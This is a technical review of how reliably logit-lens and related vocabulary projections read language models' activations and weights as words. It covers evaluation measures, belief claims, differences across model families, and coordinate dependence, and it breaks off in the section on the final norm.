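# How reliable it is to read a language model's activations and weights as words

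## What a vocabulary projection is and how its reliability can be tested

A language model is a program that computes, for a given passage, the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. It writes by choosing a likely item, appending it to the passage and running again. In computing these probabilities, the model produces intermediate vectors, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Vocabulary projection is a way to describe these vectors in words. Researchers take the matrix that the model uses to turn its last vector into scores for words, apply it to vectors from the middle of the computation or to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and look at which words score highest.

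The method takes little compute and requires no extra training. However, the multiplication produces a ranked list of words for any vector, even a random one. A readable list is therefore not by itself evidence that the vector stands for those words, and researchers need an independent check.

### From a prompt to a prediction

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A model first splits such a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in where they cut. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then replaces each token with a vector from a learned table. In the largest version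 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers.

The vectors pass through a stack of 48 layers in that version of GPT-2. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the position of "is" can receive information about "legs", "animal" and "webs". A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both steps compute an update of the same length as the vector and add it to the vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. At the start, the total at "is" encodes little more than the word itself. By the last layer, it must hold everything relevant to the next token, because the model predicts from that one vector alone, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

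To turn the final total into a prediction, the model first rescales it with the final norm (LayerNorm or RMSNorm, depending on the model). It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. For the prompt above, Claude's top token is "8". The natural explanation is that the model first identifies the animal as a spider. "Spider" is then an intermediate, a concept that the model must compute on the way to the answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

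### The logit lens and the objects it applies to

Because layers only add, it is possible to write the output exactly in terms of the residual stream at any depth. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ the update that this layer adds (the notation leaves out that attention also draws on earlier positions). Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the logits as

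$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\,W_U$$

where the sum runs over all the remaining layers. The logit lens sets that sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The logit lens gives the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers contributed nothing. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced it and found that on GPT-2 its lists of tokens became sensible guesses at the next token well before the last layer.

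Setting the later layers' updates to zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Belrose and colleagues note that these updates may be far from zero on average, in which case removing them gives the norm and the unembedding an input unlike any they normally receive. The method also assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both state this assumption explicitly. It may not hold, since a model could rotate its vectors from layer to layer and still compute the same output. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens attempt a correction by applying a further map to $h_\ell$ before the norm. This map is trained in the tuned lens and is an average derivative in the Jacobian lens.

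Zhang and colleagues give the general form as $\text{softmax}(z\,W_U)$, where $z$ can be any internal vector of the right length. The objects that researchers have put in the place of $z$ fall into three kinds:

- Activations are the vectors that a model computes on a particular prompt, such as the residual stream or the output of a single attention head. In one sentence-completion task, researchers identified heads whose output projects to the correct name, for example "Mary".
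- Weights do not depend on a prompt. Each neuron in a feed-forward network has a vector that it adds to the residual stream when active, and for one neuron the top tokens may be a cluster such as "press", "news" and "media".
- Learned directions come from a separate procedure that researchers run on the model. An example is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active directions at a time. A feature whose top tokens are "Food" and "food" gets the label "food".

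The meaning of the list depends on what is projected. For a residual stream, the list is a provisional prediction. For a weight or a learned direction, it ranks the tokens whose scores would rise if the model added that vector and no later layer changed the effect.

### Three tests and their measures

**Agreement with the model's own output.** The simplest check is to compare the lens's distribution at each layer with the model's final one. Top-1 match is the share of positions at which both put the same token first. A finer measure is the KL divergence,

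$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p$ is the final distribution, $q$ is the lens's, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the model gave "8" a probability of 0.9 and "6" a probability of 0.1, while the lens gave each 0.5. The divergence would be about 0.53 bits, and it would fall to zero if the two distributions were equal. KL divergence is not a distance. It changes when $p$ and $q$ trade places, and nostalgebraist had to correct an early reading of the GPT-2 plots as a path from input to output for this reason.

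Perplexity compares the lens with the text instead of the model, by measuring how surprising the actual next token is under the lens's distribution. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Belrose and colleagues also measure bias by taking the KL divergence between the lens's average distribution over a dataset and the model's average output distribution. This detects a lens that favours certain tokens whatever the prompt. All of these measures require a prompt and an output, so they work for activations but have no direct counterpart for weights alone.

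**Recovery of a known intermediate.** The researcher writes prompts whose intermediate is known beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. They chose one token position in each prompt and counted the intermediate as recovered if it appeared among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. The share recovered is pass@k. To get a single figure, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

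Pass@k is lenient in the number of entries it allows. Gurnee and colleagues usually report results at 25 layers, so pass@10 allows up to 250 entries, and a researcher who did not already know the answer would have to guess which of them mattered. Pass@k measures how often the lens finds a concept that should be there, but not how many of the other words on the list are spurious. A miss is also ambiguous, because the model may have reached its answer without the supposed step.

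**Causal use.** The remaining test changes the model's activations and measures the effect on its output. Every lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream. For the logit lens, this is the token's column of $W_U$. In an ablation, the researcher removes the residual stream's component along the direction for "spider", runs the rest of the model, and measures the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the change. A large divergence means the output depended on that direction.

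A swap is more specific, since it predicts what the new answer should be. Gurnee and colleagues take the directions for two tokens, $v_s$ for "spider" and $v_t$ for "ant", and place them side by side in a matrix $V$. They compute the activation's coordinates along the two, $c = V^{\dagger}h$ (with $V^{\dagger}$ the pseudoinverse of $V$), exchange the two numbers, and write the result back:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

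where $\sigma$ stands for the exchange. Everything in $h$ outside the plane of the two directions stays as it was. With directions from the Jacobian lens, Claude's answer to the web-spinning question changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. The measure is the share of prompts on which the top token becomes the answer that the swapped-in concept implies.

Such a result could still mislead if the "spider" direction contained a little of "8", because the swap would then exchange the answers directly. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that, if this were happening, swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, which supports the view that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

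Activation patching, another intervention, moves a whole activation from one prompt into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they replace one activation at layer 20 with the activation at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model predicts "Paris". For the transplanted activation, the logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Patching shows that the activation contains what distinguishes the two prompts, but not that any one word on the list describes the part responsible for the change. Ablating or swapping a single direction therefore tests a word list more directly.

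### Why a lens can pass one test and fail another

In the middle of the web-spinning prompt, a lens with perfect agreement would rank "8" first, while one with perfect recovery would rank "spider" first. No list can do both, so optimizing a lens for one measure will tend to make it worse on the other. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the final output, agreed best at every depth but was worst at recovering intermediates. The Jacobian lens was best at recovery but had the worst agreement of the three lenses through most of the model.

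A projection can also recover a word that the model's output does not depend on. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish with several different tasks, and "Spanish" appeared near the top of the list in all of them. They then replaced its direction with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

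A readout can also omit information that the model has, so a missing word is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Claude had to supply the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it produced one ("unacceptable"), although neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When it was asked to name the part of speech, adjective-related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage.

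### Present, used and believed

People use word lists to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that some information is present in the vector. The logit lens supports this claim fairly well. Unlike a probe (a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a property in activations), it has no trainable parts, so it cannot succeed by learning the task itself. Even so, a token is not always a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If only "photo" appears in the list, the reader cannot tell which word it belongs to.

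A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, and testing it requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens as correlational and hold that its tokens show at most what information can be recovered, not what the computation relies on. The philosopher Harding drew a similar distinction in 2023, proposing as one criterion for representation that the system must use the information to perform the task in question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes such attributions less general and so less explanatory. This objection has some force for claims about what a model represents, but the Spanish passages suggest that claims about what it uses have to specify the task.

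The logit lens's list of tokens changes with depth much as an opinion might, and Nostalgebraist wrote of what GPT "believes" after each layer, with the quotation marks. Belrose and colleagues argue against treating the list as a belief because it is biased. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict, since the observer could then profit by betting against the agent. In the model Belrose and colleagues measured, the logit lens gives certain tokens too much weight until the very end, so anyone who knows which tokens can predict how the list will move.

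A less biased lens would escape that argument but leave a more basic problem, which is that a single word such as "spider" can't be true or false as a belief can. The word could top the list whether the model represented the animal as a spider, as possibly a spider, or as not a spider. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal mark that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and helps determine the output. They propose four standards, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The mark should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to have learned. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation receive opposite values and a paraphrase receives the same value as the original. It should also work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it.

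Herrmann and Levinstein also show why meeting one standard isn't enough. Earlier researchers had trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but on data without negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth on the original sentences but not on the negated ones. A word list is weaker still because it has no fixed way to express "not". A person may well learn a fact from the list, but *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that this only requires the model to store the information, and the state that stores it need not be knowledge.

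Other work tests a model's belief by what happens after its first answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in a Llama model, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models that received the falsehood in a persuasive prompt applied it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on thousands of synthetic documents mostly defended it, except where it contradicted basic world knowledge. A word list with "450" at the top would not distinguish the prompted models from the trained ones. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), adding a steering vector (a direction that shifts a model's behaviour) to the activations made two 8-billion-parameter models give the same current answer as a record of evidence would have. Sixteen new observations then undid the vector's effect, while a neutral passage of equal length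 left it in place.

Language models may still have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, but they infer those beliefs from behaviour. For the web-spinning prompt, comparable evidence would include whether the model gives a spider's number of eyes as readily as its number of legs, whether its answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded, and whether its answer changes when the prompt says the animal is a caterpillar.

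## The logit lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and later model families

The logit lens works much better on some models than on others. It gave sensible predictions on GPT-2, where nostalgebraist first tried it, and poor ones on several models that other developers released over the next two years. On more recent open models, its predictions usually come close to the model's output only in the later layers.

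### GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the lens's top token at every other layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave wrong guesses with the right part of speech or register, then better guesses, which the last layers refined. Not every position went through all of these phases. After "an aut", the lens completed the word first as "autoreceptor" and later as "autoregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, although the text continued with "billion". The comma was the model's final prediction, so the lens was following the model's prediction and not the actual text. The middle layers had usually narrowed the candidates to a few, though not always in the right order. These observations come from a handful of passages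 and are not averages over a dataset.

One of those passages contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. This puzzled nostalgebraist, because the model could have found the answer simply by continuing the repetition. To copy the first "plasma", the model must have kept some record of it, but the list at the second position did not show that record in the middle layers.

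The post at first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input immediately, converting it into a prediction that the remaining layers improve. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so before the first layer the lens puts nearly all the probability on the input token. The KL divergence from the final distribution dropped sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly, whereas nostalgebraist had expected the layers to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output.

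Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested also measuring from the input, since a large drop relative to the output need not be a large move away from the input. When nostalgebraist did so, the jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller. Many input tokens also still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, well into the model. The first "plasma" stayed especially high. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not fit this explanation. The ranks of three commas in the same passage also changed very differently across layers, so the token's identity can't be the only factor. These results show that the input token quickly leaves the top of the list, which is a much weaker claim than that the model discards it.

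### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In May 2021, nostalgebraist published a notebook that tried the lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They included GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3 by the research group EleutherAI. On GPT-Neo the lens failed to extract useful information. The notebook therefore introduced a variant that keeps the last layer's update and sets only the others to zero:

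$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)]\,W_U$$

nostalgebraist wrote that a changed decoder of this kind helped dramatically with some models. Belrose and colleagues are less positive about GPT-Neo and call the variant only partially successful. In their example from the 2.7-billion-parameter version, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with the last layer kept.

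The partial improvement suggests that GPT-Neo's last layer helps convert vectors into the coordinates that the unembedding uses. But the variant is harder to interpret than the plain lens, because it gives the last layer a vector from the middle of the model. The last layer never receives such a vector in normal operation, and its response may produce some of the words on the list.

The lens had a different problem on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers, its top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. On BLOOM, it often gave the input token very high probability. In a model that uses one matrix for both input and output, this could happen simply because the layers leave much of the original token vector in place.

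The same list can therefore mean different things in different models. In GPT-2, a middle-layer list headed by "webs" is probably a guess that "webs" comes next. In BLOOM, it may only indicate that the current token is "webs". A researcher who knows the prompt can spot the repetition, but can't tell from the list whether the other words relate to the current token or to the next one.

### Bias and the betting argument

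The lens's probabilities may be skewed even where its list of tokens looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues measure this bias by comparing averages over every position in a dataset. Let $q_\ell(v)$ be the lens's average probability for token $v$ at layer $\ell$, and let $p(v)$ be the model's own average. The lens's bias at that layer is $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$, which is zero only if the two averages are equal for every token.

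Averaging across prompts cancels out errors in opposite directions. If a lens overrates "the" in one sentence and underrates it by the same amount in the next, it has no bias for "the".

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives a typical token about one sixteenth of the average probability that the model gives it (taking a geometric mean over tokens, weighted by how often the model predicts each one). Belrose and colleagues also compared the average final outputs of two models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and found a difference of 0.0068 bits by the same measure. The lens's bias in the middle of GPT-Neo is several hundred times as large.

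This bias is the basis of Belrose and colleagues' argument that the lens's outputs are not a belief that the model updates. Because a rational agent's beliefs cannot drift predictably, its current probability for a token has to equal the average of the probabilities it may hold later:

$$q_\ell(v\,|\,x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(v\,|\,x)\;\big|\;\text{information at layer } \ell\,\big]$$

Averaging both sides over all positions gives $q_\ell(v) = p(v)$, the definition of an unbiased lens. A biased lens violates the condition.

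Because of this violation, someone who sold bets at the lens's probabilities would lose money. Suppose the lens at some layer gives "the" an average probability of 1%, while the final layer gives it 5%, and "the" does come next 5% of the time. If a ticket pays $1 when the next token is "the" and is priced at the lens's probability, a buyer who takes one at every position pays one cent and collects five on average, without knowing anything about the text. Belrose and colleagues note that the expected profit has no upper limit.

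So the logit lens's probabilities on GPT-Neo can't be taken at face value as the beliefs of a rational agent. The model may still have coherent beliefs that the logit lens misreads. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction, had much lower bias on the same model, so most of the bias comes from applying the unembedding to vectors it doesn't fit. The model could also have beliefs that it updates irrationally, as people often do.

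An unbiased lens isn't necessarily a good one. A lens that ignored the prompt and always returned the model's average output would have zero bias, but its list would be useless for understanding any particular prompt.

The betting argument is about average probabilities, so frequent changes in the top token are not evidence for it. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to text from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early choices. A rational forecaster could produce the same pattern, because with almost no information about the context, the best single guess is a very common word, which is usually wrong. The result also suggests that some of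 the nonsense nostalgebraist saw in early layers came from the logit lens, since the tuned lens tends to show common words there instead.

Biased probabilities can still carry useful information. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. The inputs were summaries of the lens's output at each layer, such as its entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) and the rank of the token that the model eventually produced. For Llama 2 13B, the classifier was right 77.9% of the time with the logit lens and 77.5% with the tuned lens, compared with 59.1% for always guessing the more common outcome. The difference between the lenses was similarly small for the other two Llama models. A person who reads the top ten words doesn't have the correction for constant skew that a classifier can learn.

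### Llama and Qwen, layer by layer

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts measured how far the lens's output was from the model's final output at each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school math problems. The KL divergence between the two outputs began to fall around the middle of the model, and the overlap between their top five tokens began to rise at about the same depth.

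An experiment that didn't use the unembedding found a change at the same place, which suggests that the change isn't just an artifact of the lens. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half at earlier positions, the model's computations at later positions changed greatly. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet the second-half layers were about as important as the others for predicting the current token. The researchers conclude that the first half mostly gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the next prediction.

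The lens's output gets close to the model's final output well past the middle layers. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found the layer where the KL divergence between the two falls below half of its maximum. In Qwen 2.5 models and variants with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this happened between 75% and 95% of the way through the layers in all but one case. In the 64-layer models, it happened between layers 55 and 60. The exception was a small reasoning model on math problems, where it happened at layer 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens-based measures are somewhat unstable.

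Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used a stricter threshold of 0.1 nats, or about 0.14 bits. They gave 500 passages, each with a true-or-false question, to four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In every model, the lens came within the threshold only in the last one to three layers. The lens's relative scores for "true" and "false" began to match the correct answer almost entirely in the second half of the model.

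Chlenski and colleagues also removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured how the vector at the last position changed. The change reached nearly its full size within about the first tenth of the layers, but in the first half of the model almost none of it lay along the direction that separates "true" from "false" in the unembedding. The part along that direction grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the last 30% of the layers. Removing a sentence therefore affected the vector long before it moved the lens's scores for the two answers much. The early effect may not be a worked-out answer, but it shows that the model was carrying information that those scores did not reflect.

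An intervention experiment supports the idea that the answer to a multiple-choice question appears late in the model. Gupta and colleagues took Pythia-6.9B's activation from a sentiment question (answered "positive" or "negative") and inserted it while the model was answering a question with options A to D. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above every other token.

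### DoLa across model families

Some methods use the logit lens to change what a model writes, and their success depends on how the lens's output develops with depth. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues proposed to make models more factual, assumes that later layers add factual knowledge. A correct answer should then gain probability between an early layer and the last one, even if it does not end up on top. At each token, DoLa picks the early layer $P$ whose lens distribution differs most from the final distribution $q_L$, out of a preselected range of layers. It then scores each token by

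$$\log\frac{q_L(v)}{q_P(v)}$$

and excludes tokens whose probability is too low. Suppose the final layer gives a common misconception a probability of 0.5 and the correct answer 0.4, while the early layer gave them 0.4 and 0.1. The ratios are 1.25 and 4, so DoLa chooses the correct answer.

The original tests covered only the first generation of Llama models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated them on ten models from seven families. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and FACTOR, in which the model must prefer the factual continuation of a news passage. The table gives the percentage of items answered correctly without and with DoLa, using the best settings that Da Silva and colleagues found for each model.

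| Model | TruthfulQA, without → with | FACTOR, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

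Only Llama 1 improved clearly on both tests, and part of its reported gain came from a scoring error. The original paper reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 on a second TruthfulQA measure, but with properly normalized probabilities the score rose only to 0.52.

Da Silva and colleagues then plotted the lens's probabilities for correct and incorrect answers at each layer. Both stayed low through most of the model and rose sharply at the same layer. Early-layer probabilities therefore reveal little about which answer is gaining, and dividing by them adds mostly noise. In Gemma 2 9B, unlike the other models they examined, the lens gave the top token a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers, so a high probability there doesn't show that the model has settled on a prediction.

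The DoLa results undermine the assumption that a pattern seen through the lens in one model family will hold in another. They are not direct evidence that the lens misreads these models. If both answers do emerge only in a model's late layers, an accurate lens would show that, and DoLa would still fail.

### Which causes researchers have tested

The differences appear to correspond to model family. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared how predictions develop across the layers of popular 32-layer models. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models formed separate clusters from the early layers onward. Models within a family share their architecture, training data and often a common ancestor, so the clusters do not show what causes the differences.

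Hu and colleagues found that, within the Qwen 2.5 family, the lens approaches the final output slightly later in larger models, as a proportion of their layers. Extra training on long chains of reasoning did not significantly change this depth, and neither did the difficulty of the task, which ranged from everyday sentence completion to competition math.

Da Silva and colleagues suspected that the late, sudden rise in answer probabilities came from the second stage of pretraining, in which many developers continue on higher-quality text at a much lower learning rate. They checked this on OLMo, whose developers had released checkpoints from throughout training. The lens's output looked about the same after the first stage as after the second, and the late rise was already there after 100 billion tokens. This counts against the explanation for OLMo, but Da Silva and colleagues caution that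 the question can't be settled from one model. They also compared the models' numbers of layers and attention heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and context lengths, and found no pattern. Since the models also differ in their training data and optimization, this comparison could easily miss a real effect.

Several other explanations remain guesses. Gemma 2 9B was trained partly to imitate another model's output (distillation), which might explain its early confidence, but it is a single case. Da Silva and colleagues also suggest that the amount and quality of training data may matter. For GPT-Neo, Arora proposed in a forum comment that the cause might be training without dropout, but did not report a test. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

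The most controlled comparison concerns weight tying, which means using one matrix for both input and output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. Even with a tuned lens trained for each model, the KL divergence at the input layer was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, though the gap narrowed in later layers. The two runs used different versions of the training data, so tying may not explain all of the gap.

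Lopardo and colleagues traced the effect to early training, when the learning signal from the output side is much stronger than the one from the input side. The shared matrix ends up more like an ordinary output matrix than an input one, so the first layers have to work with token vectors better suited to output. Strengthening the input-side signal during training reduced the imbalance, which supports this account. Lopardo and colleagues did not measure how tying affects the plain logit lens, so the size of that effect is less clear. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo both tie their matrices, so tying alone can't explain why the lens worked on GPT-2 and failed on GPT-Neo.

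## How coordinates and the unembedding matrix shape the word list

The word list from a vocabulary projection depends on the unembedding matrix as well as the projected vector. Some tokens rank high for almost any vector, and a vector in the wrong coordinates gives a misleading list even if it contains the right information. An example with two dimensions and three tokens can show most of these effects.

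Suppose the tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (2, 2), and a researcher wants to read the state $h$ = (3, 1). If we leave out the final norm for now, each token's score is the dot product of its vector with $h$. A scores 3, B scores 1 and C scores 8, so the list is C, A, B.

Yet $h$ points more nearly towards A than towards C. Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, is 0.949 for A and 0.894 for C. If $u_t$ is the vector of token $t$ and $\theta_t$ its angle to $h$, then

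$$\text{score}(t) = \|h\|\,\|u_t\|\cos\theta_t$$

The length of $h$ can't affect the order because it is the same for every token, but the length of $u_t$ can. C comes first because its vector is 2.83 times as long as A's. The model uses scores to make its predictions, so C is what it would predict from $h$. Ranking by cosine instead shows which token's direction is most similar to that of $h$.

### Rotations

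If the researcher rotates $h$ by 90 degrees to (−1, 3) and leaves the token vectors alone, the scores become −1 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. The list is now C, B, A. Rotating the token vectors by the same angle restores the original scores of 3, 1 and 8. More generally, for any invertible matrix $D$,

$$hW_U = (hD)(D^{-1}W_U)$$

One can therefore rotate a whole network, adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, without changing any output or logit lens readout. (One must first move the norm's learned gain into the neighbouring matrices, and with LayerNorm the rotation must not change the direction that the norm removes.) In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude from such cases that any quantity that changes when someone rewrites a model's weights without changing its function is a property of that way of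 writing the weights, not of the model.

A change of coordinates between layers affects the readout because the unembedding matrix fits only the last layer's coordinates. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers often carry a direction unchanged from one layer to another simply because both layers use vectors with the same number of dimensions.

*interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why the coordinates might stay the same anyway. First, each layer adds its update to the existing vector through a skip connection, so whatever the layer does not change stays in the old coordinates. Second, weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, discourages the large updates that a change of coordinates would need. To rotate $h$ by 90 degrees, for example, a single layer would have to add (−4, 2), which is longer than $h$ itself, and it would have to rotate every other state in the same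 way.

But weight decay also favours spreading a change over many layers, and a slow rotation needs only a small update at each one. Turning a vector 90 degrees over 48 layers takes less than 2 degrees per layer, or an update of about 3% of the vector's length. Skip connections therefore give neighbouring layers similar coordinates, but distant layers, such as 5 and 48, may still use different ones. Belrose and colleagues measured a gradual drift of this kind in Pythia.

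*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a related problem in a transformer built from units meant to be easy to interpret. In the middle layers, the plain unembedding turned what these units write into illegible word lists. With a trained map for each layer, the computation behind a completion became visible several layers earlier. Oskin attributes this to a rotated coordinate frame. That may be right, but such a map can do more than rotate, and the architecture is unusual, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models.

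### Shifts and stretches

Now add (−1, −1) to every token vector and leave $h$ at (3, 1).

| Token | Vector, before → after | Score, before → after | Cosine, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) → (0, −1) | 3 → −1 | 0.949 → −0.316 |
| B | (0, 1) → (−1, 0) | 1 → −3 | 0.316 → −0.949 |
| C | (2, 2) → (1, 1) | 8 → 4 | 0.894 → 0.894 |

Every score falls by 4. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the ranks and probabilities stay the same, and C keeps its 99.2%. But the cosines change. A's cosine drops from the highest to a negative value, and C's is now the highest. A researcher who ranks tokens by cosine would name a different top token for each matrix, even though the two matrices always give the same prediction.

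*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general form of this freedom, in which any shift of the token vectors and any invertible change of coordinates leave the output distribution the same. A theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives the converse for a class of models. If two models in that class have the same output distribution, their final states must be related by an invertible linear map, and so must their shifted token vectors. No number of observed predictions can narrow the choice further.

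The shift leaves the model's output unchanged only if the model has separate matrices for input and output. With a single shared matrix, shifting the token vectors would also change what the first layer receives, and so in general what the model computes. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) compare eight models in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. Six have separate matrices, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, while Gemma 2 9B and OPT-13B use one matrix for both. In the six, the training loss is the same for every shift, so the position of the token vectors depends on how training started and on details of the optimizer. A list ranked by cosine therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

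Stretching one axis has a similar effect. If we halve the first coordinate of $h$ and double the first coordinate of each token vector, the scores are still 3, 1 and 8, but the cosine is now 0.832 for A and 0.992 for C, so C again overtakes A. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to two small trained image classifiers by inserting an invertible map before the last layer and its inverse after it. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two states changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other, and only about eight of a state's ten nearest neighbours stayed in the top ten. The same algebra applies to language models, because their last step is also a linear map.

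Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in it are facts about the model people use. But they argue that such facts concern one training run, and that anyone who wants to claim more should show that the angles are stable across runs. This seems the right standard for word lists. A cosine list for a given matrix is reproducible, but it does not establish which concept is "closest" to a state in any sense relevant to the model's computation.

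### The gain and offset of the final norm

In a real model the final norm comes between the state and the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$. RMSNorm skips the subtraction, divides by the root mean square and has no offset. If $\hat h$ is the state after the division, then

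$$\text{logits} = \hat h\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W_U + \beta W_U$$

Dividing $h$ by its root mean square scales all of its scores by the same factor, so it changes the probabilities but not the order. In the example, the root mean square is 2.24, and dividing by it lowers the probability of C from 99% to 87%.

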